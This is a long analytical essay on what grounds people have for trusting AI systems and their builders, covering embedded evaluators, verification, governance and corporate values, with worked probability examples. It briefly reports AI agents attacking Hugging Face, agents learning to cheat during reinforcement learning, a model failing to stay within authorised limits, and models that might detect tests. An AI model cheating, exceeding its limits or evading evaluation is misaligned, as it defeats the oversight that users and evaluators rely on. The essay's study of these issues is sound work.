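Proof is more useful today for the simple software around a model than for the model itself. An engineer could write a small program that blocks any recommendation above a fixed dose, and prove that it always does so, whatever the model produces. The hospital would then have to trust the doctors who set the limit and the program that checked the proof. It would not need to trust the model's builder to prevent overdoses, although the model could still favour one manufacturer's drugs at safe doses.

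### Evaluators inside the company

Some of the hospital's questions are about the company's conduct, such as whether it tested the model as thoroughly as it says and whether it ignored any warnings. To find out, somebody has to look inside the company. To check the claim that the company tested this version on 10,000 prescriptions, an evaluator might find the records and repeat part of the test. She would also ask the staff what they had left out. If she publishes the hash of the file she examined, the hospital can confirm that it has the same file, which makes the signature much more useful.

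Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, as on the model itself. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, was hoping to do this kind of work itself, but the history of the July attack supports its point about timing.

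In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

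According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the plan would give evaluators desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. Evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too.

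Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because Anthropic will pay it directly and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

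OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, the kind of training in which the July agents learned to cheat. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which sounds more like consultancy than an audit.

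Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, due to begin in early December, to a handful of models, some of OpenAI's internal tests of them, and many transcripts of past training. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

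Critics think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, calls the September promise an overpromise that OpenAI wants to "quietly walk back". Transluce's description of its own access supports Korbak, though he may have a grievance over his dismissal. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

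Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. The best part of the terms may be that Apollo and Transluce can publicly explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and that Transluce will list the requests OpenAI refused. A hospital choosing a model could learn from such a list even if the evaluators found nothing wrong.

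OpenAI's right to ask for redactions may also matter less than it seems. METR (2025) reported that when OpenAI reviewed an earlier METR assessment before publication, it asked METR to remove one reference to a confidential draft, and METR's conclusions did not change. But that was a single assessment, and it covered OpenAI's methods rather than a scandal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agrees to monitor its models and to have an internal team, then an external auditor or evaluator, check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure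 that any problems get fixed.

The accord leaves the companies much freedom. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, and that the companies are to work out standards among themselves in regular meetings. OpenAI said in November that its new assessments supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. If he is right, a company can satisfy the accord with much less access than Altman had promised two weeks before signing it.

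The hospital's supplier is probably too small to be among the six. If it built its product on one of their models, an audit under the accord might cover the original model but not the supplier's fine-tuning, where a paid preference for one manufacturer would most likely be introduced. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, and a law could apply to suppliers that no voluntary accord covers.

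### Who checks the checkers

If the hospital trusts the model because an evaluator approved it, perhaps somebody should check the evaluator, and then somebody should check that person. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article about the accord, is subtitled "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in one answer, but the question is fair. Wheeler met much the same objection to his compiler check.

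The problem gets worse when evaluators themselves rely on AI. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material to read in six days that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report's statement that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the quoted words are the investigators' own.) Anyone who relied on their findings was partly relying on other AI systems, which nobody had verified to the same standard.

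The usual reply is that the hospital doesn't need a perfect checker at the end of the chain. It needs several imperfect ones who are unlikely to fail together. Wheeler's method relied on the same idea. Suppose each of *k* evaluators has a probability *q* of missing or concealing a serious flaw, and their failures are independent except for a probability *c* that something makes them all fail at once, such as the company's withholding the same document from everyone. Then

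*P*(all of them fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ

If three evaluators each fail 20% of the time and have no common cause of failure, the probability that all three fail is 0.8%. The hospital might reasonably prefer that to relying on one builder it believes is 95% trustworthy. But if *c*, the probability that a common cause makes every evaluator fail, is 10%, the probability that all three fail rises to about 10.7%. Adding a fourth evaluator lowers the risk only to 10.1%, while halving *c* with three evaluators lowers it to 5.8%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that once there are a few evaluators, the hospital should care more about what they have in common than about how many there are.

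It helps if the checkers have opposed interests, because a payment or threat that would silence one may not work on another. The hospital's insurer loses money if the model injures patients, and a rival supplier benefits from finding a fault. The rival might invent one, but the hospital can ask which prescription triggers the fault and try it. Anyone with the model can check a reported fault, but a report of no faults requires much more trust in whoever wrote it.

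OpenAI's four assessors only partly meet this standard. They are separate organisations that use different methods, but OpenAI decides what all of them can see. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator does not have the opposed interests the reply requires if the company it evaluates might buy it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Doubts about the science are harder to resolve by adding evaluators, because people who use the same immature methods may all miss the same flaw.

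### Whether a check can reach intentions

Signatures and proofs don't reveal a company's intentions, and a model's weights don't show why the company trained it as it did. An evaluator with inside access to the company has a better chance of finding out. Courts infer what people meant from their messages and from what they did when they learned of a problem, and an evaluator could do the same. If the hospital's supplier trained its model to favour one manufacturer, somebody probably discussed the payment and somebody else had to prepare the training examples, so an evaluator could look for evidence of both.

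Limits on reading messages and talking to staff therefore especially damage any inquiry into intentions. Mowshowitz quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publish that fact. These terms protect OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but they also give it considerable control over the evidence that would best explain its motives.

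The assessors are also mostly looking for models that defy their developers, rather than for bias the developers intended. Apollo's task, as ITPro describes it, is to find out whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". A model that secretly favoured its developer because the developer wanted it to would not be working against those intentions, and could pass. After the July attack, it is reasonable to look for misalignment first. But to address the hospital's worry about a paid preference, an evaluator would have to compare the model's behaviour with what patients need, whatever the company wanted.

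A company's values are harder to check than its intentions for a particular model, because they concern conflicts that may not have arisen yet. The best evidence available is probably what the company did the last time a worrying test result threatened a launch date, which an evaluator can find out. Amodei writes in his November essay that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A requirement is much easier to check than willingness. If the hospital's contract obliges the supplier to withdraw a model that fails a certain test, an evaluator can see whether the supplier did so, and the hospital can trust the arrangement without knowing what the supplier values.

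### The three grounds compared

For the hospital, the three grounds for trust compare as follows.

| | What it observes | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Builder-based trust** | The supplier's owners, sources of income, stated aims and past conduct | The supplier's aims tend to end up in the model, and outsiders can learn what they are | Accidents, incompetence and well-hidden motives |
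| **Behaviour-based trust** | The model's test results and its record on real prescriptions | Future prescriptions will resemble past ones, and nobody designed a flaw to escape the tests | Rare failures, planted preferences and the effects of the next update |
| **Verification-based trust** | Signatures, training records, proofs, and what evaluators find inside the company | The keys are safe, someone chose the right claims to check, and the checkers won't all fail together | Anything outside the claims checked, usually including why the supplier made its choices |

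## Whether the builder and their values are too vague to guide trust

The hospital can take its supplier's values into account only if the supplier has values and they last long enough to matter. Critics of builder-based trust doubt both, and add that it is often unclear which company, or which people in it, the word "builder" refers to. This objection is more basic than the complaint that builders' aims are hard to discover. If "the builder's values" doesn't refer to anything definite, those values can't be evidence of what a model is disposed to do, and premise 4 of the argument fails.

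### Who the builder is

Suppose three companies helped make the traveller's assistant. A large AI company trained a base model, turned it into a general assistant and released the weights. A smaller firm fine-tuned it on several thousand booking conversations. A travel website then rented the fine-tuned model, wrote the system prompt, connected the assistant to its payment system and put its name on the product. The traveller has heard only of the website. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the term "developers" simplifies such supply chains, in which a user could trust or distrust any of the companies.

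She will do better if she starts from a particular worry and asks which company could have caused it. If she is worried about commissions, the company to consider is the website, which deals with the hotels and can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon. If the assistant gives a slanted account of a border dispute near her destination, the slant more likely comes from the company that trained the original model. Telling Qwen to be neutral weakened its preference for China but did not remove it. If the assistant keeps getting refund rules wrong, the fine-tuner may have used bad examples.

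Later builders can also undo some of what earlier ones did. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects that China censors. To predict the model's answers on those subjects, people needed to know about Perplexity rather than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was still the relevant company for subjects that Perplexity had not tried to change.

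A rough calculation shows where the traveller should look first. Suppose the chance that a company's work has turned the assistant against her is 2% for the original developer, 2% for the fine-tuner and 10% for the website, and that these are independent. The chance that at least one of them has done so is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 13.6%

This would fall only to 11.8% if she learned that the original developer's work was harmless, but to 4% if she learned the same about the website. The numbers are invented, but they show that she can learn something useful without investigating the whole chain.

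Each company also contains many people, and averaging their values would not help much. Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* illustrates why with a class of students. The class reliably brings its textbooks because enough of the students each bring one. It also creates a relaxed atmosphere, but that depends in a more complicated way on what the students do. A company's decision to take a hotel's money is more like the atmosphere. Nine in ten employees could hate the idea without affecting the decision if six people in the sales team negotiate the contracts and nobody else reads them.

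So the values that count are mainly those of the people who can make the decision or stop it. Other staff may still affect the model by accident, as raters do when their tastes influence which answers they prefer. Good people also do not guarantee a good company. Bennett (2023) points out in *Trusting groups* that someone can have confidence in an organisation's members and still expect them to fail because of its internal dysfunction. This fits what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when the people handling an outage did not know what their colleagues had already seen.

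### Whether a company can have intentions

Suppose the travel website has three directors, who must decide whether to let hotels pay for a better place in the assistant's recommendations. They agree that the company should do this if and only if it needs the money and this would not harm customers. They vote as follows.

| | The company needs the money | Customers would not be harmed | The company should sell placements |
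|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for selling placements, and a majority rejects the conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that claims to have purposes will face it, and must resolve it by reasoning consistently as a whole, even where its members' separate votes are inconsistent when combined. If the website's rules require the board to vote on the reasons and then do whatever follows from them, the company's policy will be to sell placements, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

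Pettit and Christian List developed this idea in their book *Group Agency* (2011). As *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) explains, they hold that groups can literally believe and desire things, and that these attitudes can't be analysed in terms of the members' attitudes. On their view, a company counts as an agent because it has a working method for turning what it believes and wants into action, not because of some mysterious force beyond its members. This would help the traveller, who might find evidence of a company's intentions in its rules and minutes, without having to know what anyone there is thinking.

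But a sceptic can use the same example. Director C could stop the sale by pretending to think it would harm customers. The company would then officially believe that selling placements is harmful, but only because she voted tactically. An outsider would predict the company's next decision better by studying her than by studying its official beliefs.

A blunter sceptic says that companies have only incentives. Schneier's remark that corporations are as immoral as they can get away with comes close to this. On this view, the traveller need only ask what is profitable for the company, not what it wants. But a company's incentives usually conflict. Selling placements brings in money this year and may drive customers away next year, and managers under the same pressures can disagree about which matters more. If the sceptic identifies the strongest incentive only after seeing what the company does,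 the theory fits anything the company might have done. To predict what the company will do, the sceptic has to say how it ranks its incentives, and a stable ranking is very close to what "values" meant.

Hawley accepts that groups act, but questions whether anyone needs to call them trustworthy as well as reliable. She compares a group's public statement to a reading from a complex machine. People can hold the machine's designers, operators and maintainers responsible for its accuracy without thinking that anyone has personally vouched for the reading. They can also resent whoever helped to produce a misleading report, even if they never learn the names. She adds that people can demand that institutions, or at least public ones, be reliable in every way that would be convenient, though they can't demand this of other individuals. AI companies are mostly private, so this may not apply to them.

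Bennett distinguishes trusting a company from relying on it. Someone who disapproved of drug companies' motives might have relied on them to develop a Covid vaccine quickly, because the companies wanted the profit, without trusting them at all. For trust in a group to make sense, he thinks the group only needs to be able to take on commitments, understand and act on them, and respond to reasons that other people give it. A company takes on a commitment to obey the pollution laws just by running a factory, and it doesn't need feelings to do so.

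The traveller doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either view she would want to read the company's contracts with the hotels and find out who approves them. Hawley's view would also lead her to examine the processes behind the company's conduct and the people who maintain them, while Bennett's would lead her to examine the company's commitments and its ability to keep them. If the board approved a plan to sell placements, the engineers carried it out and the sales team sent the invoices, then the company meant to do it in any sense that matters to a customer. It is harder to say what the company's values would lead it to do in a situation its board has never discussed.

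### Whether values last

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research venture, and investors now own most of its commercial business. Its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned in less than a week. *Trusting AI is hard*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says the company has since moved further from its founding principles by commercialising rapidly and working for the US military. Its stated principles have changed too. Its 2018 charter said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in many respects, should benefit everyone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles Altman published in 2026 as more personal, conciliatory and political. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* takes its title from a phrase that users can read as fair warning that the company may also revise its principles.

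Anthropic made a more specific change in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's values may have changed, or they may have stayed the same while the company changed its mind about how to act on them, perhaps because it thought that a careful company would achieve little by stopping while others carried on. Or the company may always have put its competitive position first, and keeping the pledge had never required enough sacrifice to show this. These explanations imply quite different things about its future conduct, but all of them fit the new policy. Seven months later, Amodei was calling for the whole industry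 to slow down. This fits the second explanation best but doesn't rule out the others, since a general slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than pausing alone.

How much this matters depends partly on how long a user needs the builder to stay the same. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that a new leader, owner or policy changes how a company treats its users. Its present priorities then have about a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of lasting five years, but a nearly 99% chance of lasting another month. So the hospital, which may build its pharmacy around the model, has to take the problem into account, while the traveller who wants a hotel for next week can mostly ignore it.

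How much a builder's future values matter also depends on whether the builder can still change the model. A new owner can't alter a fixed file on the hospital's own computers, so a contract that lets the hospital refuse updates would protect it against much of the uncertainty about those values, though refusing updates would also mean missing improvements.

### Trust without inner values

Defenders of builder-based trust can answer much of the objection by looking at what outsiders can observe instead of appealing to inner values. The philosophy of trust offers two ways to do this.

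The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that people usually trust someone because it is in that person's interest to take their interests seriously. He called this encapsulated interest. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he explains that the trusted person values the continuing relationship and so has their own reasons to look after the truster's interests. The traveller could apply this idea to her travel website without deciding whether the website has a conscience. She would ask how much her future business is worth to it, how easily she could leave, and whether she would notice if it cheated her.

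The answers can be put into a simple inequality. Let *v* be the profit that the website makes from her each year, *s* the chance that she stays from one year to the next if nothing goes wrong, *d* the chance that she notices being cheated and leaves, and *g* what the website gains by cheating her once. Her expected future custom is worth *vs*/(1 − *s*), so cheating pays when

*g* > *d* × *vs*/(1 − *s*)

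If she brings in $40 a year and *s* is 80%, her future business is worth $160. If a hotel offers the website $30 to steer her there, the website can expect to gain by accepting unless she has at least a 19% chance of noticing. If she would also tell ten customers like her, and all of them would leave, the website has $1,760 to lose and can expect to lose money by cheating her if she has even a 2% chance of noticing. If every rival sold placements too, she might have nowhere else to go, and the website could cheat her openly.

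So encapsulated interest gives the traveller little protection unless customers can notice a problem and leave, and they are unlikely to notice hidden dispositions. The website may also value its relationship with the hotel, another customer, more than its relationship with her. Hardin's account doesn't remove these problems, but it replaces a vague question about values with several smaller ones that she can partly answer.

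Hawley, in her work on trust between individuals, argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that she did not think motives or goodwill distinguished trust from mere reliance. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch, you may rely on the leftovers without trusting the colleague, who never undertook to feed you. Distrust also requires a commitment. In an example from the University of St Andrews, a politician who has promised to act democratically but has a history of corruption deserves distrust, while a doctor who never undertook to prescribe opioids does not deserve distrust for suggesting another treatment.

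On this account, the traveller should find out what the company behind the website has promised to do and whether it usually does it. If the company has never said how it ranks hotels, she has no promise about the rankings to trust. Hawley doubted that groups need this kind of trustworthiness, but companies do make promises, and people can count how many of them a company keeps.

Bennett thinks Hawley went too far in leaving out motives. He imagines a friend who promises to come to the pub, forgets, and turns up anyway because she made the same promise to someone else. She did what she had promised, but only by luck, so her arrival is no evidence that she can be trusted. Bennett therefore holds that a trustworthy person acts because of the commitment. The same applies to companies. If a website has never sold placements only because no hotel has offered enough, it has kept its promise so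 far, but the traveller would be unwise to rely on that promise once a hotel offers more. A company's priorities therefore still matter, but the question is narrower, namely what makes the company keep a particular promise and what would make it stop.

### Statements and structures

How much a piece of evidence tells the traveller about a company depends on how likely a company that didn't care about her would be to produce it as well. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds that the company would put its users first by

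*P*(evidence, given that it would) / *P*(evidence, given that it would not)

Published statements of values do badly on this test. Suppose 99% of companies that would put users first publish such a statement, and so do 95% of those that wouldn't. Seeing the statement would then raise the traveller's probability that a company would put users first from 50% to 51%. Hawley describes groups, such as lobbying firms and PR agencies, whose staff do their jobs well precisely when the group's statements are unreliable. The people who write a company's values page may be in a similar position.

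Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are more useful than most statements of a developer's values because they are specific. The Model Spec tells OpenAI's models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. The constitution tells Anthropic's model, Claude, to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A dishonest company could have written the same sentences, but outsiders can check whether the models follow them. If testers found that ChatGPT pushed users towards OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions, they could show that either the company had broken its word or its training had failed.

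Bennett gives the example of a factory that may be polluting a river. A worried neighbour can take the company's word, read the evidence it submits to the regulator, or test the waste water. The company chooses what goes into its statements and submissions, but not what a test of the water finds. A constitution is like the company's word, a safety report is like the submission to the regulator, and testing a model's behaviour is like testing the water, at least if the model does not detect the test. A detailed constitution matters mostly because people can use it to decide what to test for.

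A company's governance structure is harder to fake, because it gives particular people the power to say no. Anthropic, for example, has a trust whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose most of its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it. But according to The Brussels Times, Altman got himself reinstated with support from Microsoft and a team of lawyers and advisers, and most of his doubters were then purged. The board's formal power was not enough once the company's backers wanted him back. Someone who had read OpenAI's founding documents in October 2023, the month before the firing, would have known who could dismiss Altman but would have wrongly expected the dismissal to last.

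Outsiders also find it hard to see whether a governance structure is working. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes how two nonprofit watchdogs compiled legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture. Even after that much work, the picture was still partly second-hand. A board that quietly stops a bad decision every month may leave no public trace, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a board that never stops anything.

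### Promises and conduct that costs money

A record of kept promises is better evidence than a statement, provided that keeping them was sometimes inconvenient. Anthropic's pledge to pause never faced that test in public, because the company withdrew it first. On Hawley's account, we can trust or distrust someone to do something only if they have a commitment to do it, so a patient can neither trust nor distrust a doctor to prescribe opioids the doctor never promised. Oddly, this means that someone who trusted Anthropic in January 2026 to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards could, by March, neither trust nor distrust it to pause when it lacked a clear lead, because it was no longer committed to doing so.

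That seems too lenient. Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is much better than breaking a promise in secret, and companies shouldn't keep bad policies forever. But a company that withdraws one promise because of competitive pressure might withdraw others for the same reason. Its users would be sensible to rely less on promises that would put it behind its rivals than on those it can easily keep. OpenAI's failure so far to give outside evaluators all the access it pledged is a similar warning.

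Conduct that costs money should be the hardest evidence to fake, and OpenAI produced a good deal of it in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In September it stopped training its newest models again after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. It then dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

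OpenAI's withdrawal of the model is strong evidence that it cares about other people only if selfish companies would rarely do the same. Suppose 60% of companies that put users first would withdraw a model in these circumstances, against 15% of selfish companies. Starting from even odds, the withdrawal would raise the probability that OpenAI puts users first to 80%. But OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company that summer, and even a purely selfish company would have feared that a second attack might hurt its business. If 45% of selfish companies would also have withdrawn the model, the probability rises only to 57%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the second pair is probably closer to the truth.

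The decision looks better on Hardin's account. A company that loses money when its products cause harm has a reason to prevent the harm, so he would not ask whether OpenAI withdrew the model out of concern for others or fear for itself. To him, the withdrawal would be decent evidence that OpenAI's interests were close enough to everyone else's in this case, but much weaker evidence of what the company would do if the people harmed couldn't trace the harm to OpenAI.

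To learn what a builder values, outsiders would need to see cases in which doing the right thing was expensive and nobody would have found out if the company hadn't done it. Most companies must have such cases, but almost by definition outsiders don't hear about them. Evaluators inside a company might come across a few.

### The investigation of Sam Altman

Some people think the character of a company's leader is a better guide than any of this. In April 2026, the New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people, reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos, and obtained more than 200 pages of documents.

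The memos came from people who had worked closely with Altman, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some OpenAI board members took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role on which they thought humanity's future depended. The article also covered possible fraud and Altman's connections in the Gulf, which the reporters discussed with Kate Klonick on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*).

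Altman replied on his blog a few days later, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. As quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he called the New Yorker article "incendiary" but also said he had handled himself badly in the conflict with the previous board and that being "conflict-averse" had caused great pain for him and OpenAI. He apologized to people he had hurt. He also said he had always worked for the company's mission and was proud of refusing to give Elon Musk the control he wanted over OpenAI. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he later called "incendiary" a bad choice of word. In May, testifying in a trial about his dealings with Musk, he described himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to an Associated Press headline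 in Fortune.

The allegations deserve some weight because they came from people who saw Altman at work, and because Sutskever and Amodei wrote their memos while still at OpenAI. Both have since founded rival companies, so they have a reason to want the memos believed now, but they had no obvious reason of that kind when they wrote them. They may still have lost arguments at work, and people who lose arguments don't always describe the winners fairly. A year and a half of reporting on another AI company's chief executive might also have turned up unhappy former colleagues. The investigation is therefore better evidence about Altman than about how he compares with his competitors.

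Altman's own admissions may be the most reliable part, since people seldom invent faults in themselves. The Decoder says that many of the most critical details came from his conversations with the reporters, including his remark that his "vibes" did not fit traditional thinking about AI safety. But being conflict-averse is a fairly mild fault to confess. It sounds much better than dishonesty, and it could explain why a leader told different people what each wanted to hear, which is how the article portrays him, according to The Brussels Times.

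Even if all the allegations were true, they would not show that ChatGPT has a hidden disposition to work against its users. They would mainly weaken other evidence. If OpenAI's chief executive misleads his colleagues, the company's published principles are weaker evidence, and so is its board's oversight, because the board learns much of what it knows from him. Test results from independent laboratories would be unaffected, so the traveller would have more reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on Altman.

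In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack, and suggests that his decisions may need outside review. Someone who admires Altman could agree. A leader's character matters most where nobody can overrule him, and it is often easier to find out whether anyone can than to find out what he is like.

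### How much of the objection survives

Much of the vagueness disappears when a user asks about a particular company and a particular promise. The traveller can ask whether the website takes money from hotels, whether it has promised not to let this affect its recommendations, and what it did the last time keeping a promise would have cost it money. These questions have definite answers, though she may not get them. She can ask them without having a theory of corporate minds or knowing what the company's priorities will be in ten years.

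The objection is much stronger against ranking companies by their general goodness. OpenAI withdrew a model it could have sold, and offered outside evaluators less than its chief executive had promised. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, then gave evaluators more access than before. Anyone combining such facts into a single score for each company's values would have to decide how much each fact counts, and two reasonable people could easily rank the companies in opposite orders.

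It also remains where no promise applies and the company no longer needs its customers' goodwill. Hardin's account depends on the company wanting the relationship to continue, and a company whose AI had become indispensable, or powerful enough to make it rich in some other way, might stop caring whether its customers were satisfied. Commitments would protect people only if somebody could still hold the company to them. *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?* argues that corporations have this duty when they hold market or political power, or when people have no alternative to dealing with them. The largest AI companies may come to meet all these conditions. But a company may not fulfil its duty, and people would then have to depend on what its leaders valued, with very little past conduct to judge that by.

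## Whether knowing the builder is too much to ask

The traveller could spend an evening finding out whether her travel website takes money from hotels, what it has promised about this and whether it keeps its promises. She would then have to do the same for the company that trained the model, and for the makers of whatever assistants her bank and her children's school use. Some critics therefore say that users can't reasonably be expected to base their trust on who built a system. Others object that no company would pass an honest test of character, so people who applied one would have to give up on AI altogether.

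These objections need different answers, because experts could spare users the work of investigating companies and still report that none deserved trust.

Pooling the work would save a lot of it. If a million people use the website's assistant and each needs three hours to research the company, they will spend three million hours, or about 1,500 working years, and most will never see a contract. Ten investigators with a right to read the contracts could do better in one year. But no single user has much reason to pay them, since she would benefit from their report even if only other people paid. This is a familiar argument for leaving such work to governments.

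### Medicines and aircraft

People take pills made by companies they can't name and board aircraft without asking what the manufacturer's directors care about. If that is reasonable when a mistake could kill them, it seems odd to demand that they know the values of whoever built a program that books hotels.

Their behaviour is reasonable mainly because of what other people have done. A regulator reviews the trial evidence before a company may sell a new drug, and inspects the factories. Aircraft designs, airlines and pilots all need certificates. Injured people can sue, which gives a company a reason to be careful even if it doesn't care about them. After a crash, public investigators work out the cause and publish it so other airlines can avoid the same fault.

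Societies built these safeguards slowly, and often after disasters. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. No law required companies to test their medicines for safety until Congress passed one the following year.

AI assistants have only parts of this system.

| | Medicines and aircraft | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
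| **Licensing** | A regulator must approve the product before sale. | Most countries don't license general assistants, though software that counts as a medical device may need approval. |
| **Liability** | Victims can sue under well-developed rules. | Victims can sue, but courts have decided few cases. |
| **Accident investigation** | Public investigators have legal powers and don't answer to the maker. | The company investigates itself or invites outsiders. |

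The hospital is better placed than the traveller here, because its prescription checker may count as a medical device. Liability law gives the traveller some help. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement discounts. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger won without knowing anything about the airline's values or who had built the chatbot, but he did know that he had lost money. A traveller whose assistant favours a sponsor's hotel without telling her may never find out that she has a reason to sue.

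Accident investigation is the weakest of the three. OpenAI chose to let outsiders examine the attack on Hugging Face, and asked them to consider only one week of events. An airline could not set such limits on the official inquiry into a crash.

A drug company also generally has to satisfy the regulator again if it wants to change a pill's formula, whereas an AI company can change its assistant overnight. A licence for an assistant would therefore have to cover updates, or it would soon be out of date.

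Even in aviation, passengers can't always ignore the manufacturer. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The American regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software. So passengers had been depending on Boeing's honesty without realising it. After the second crash, the travel site Kayak let customers filter out flights by aircraft model, and it was sensible for customers to want that option.

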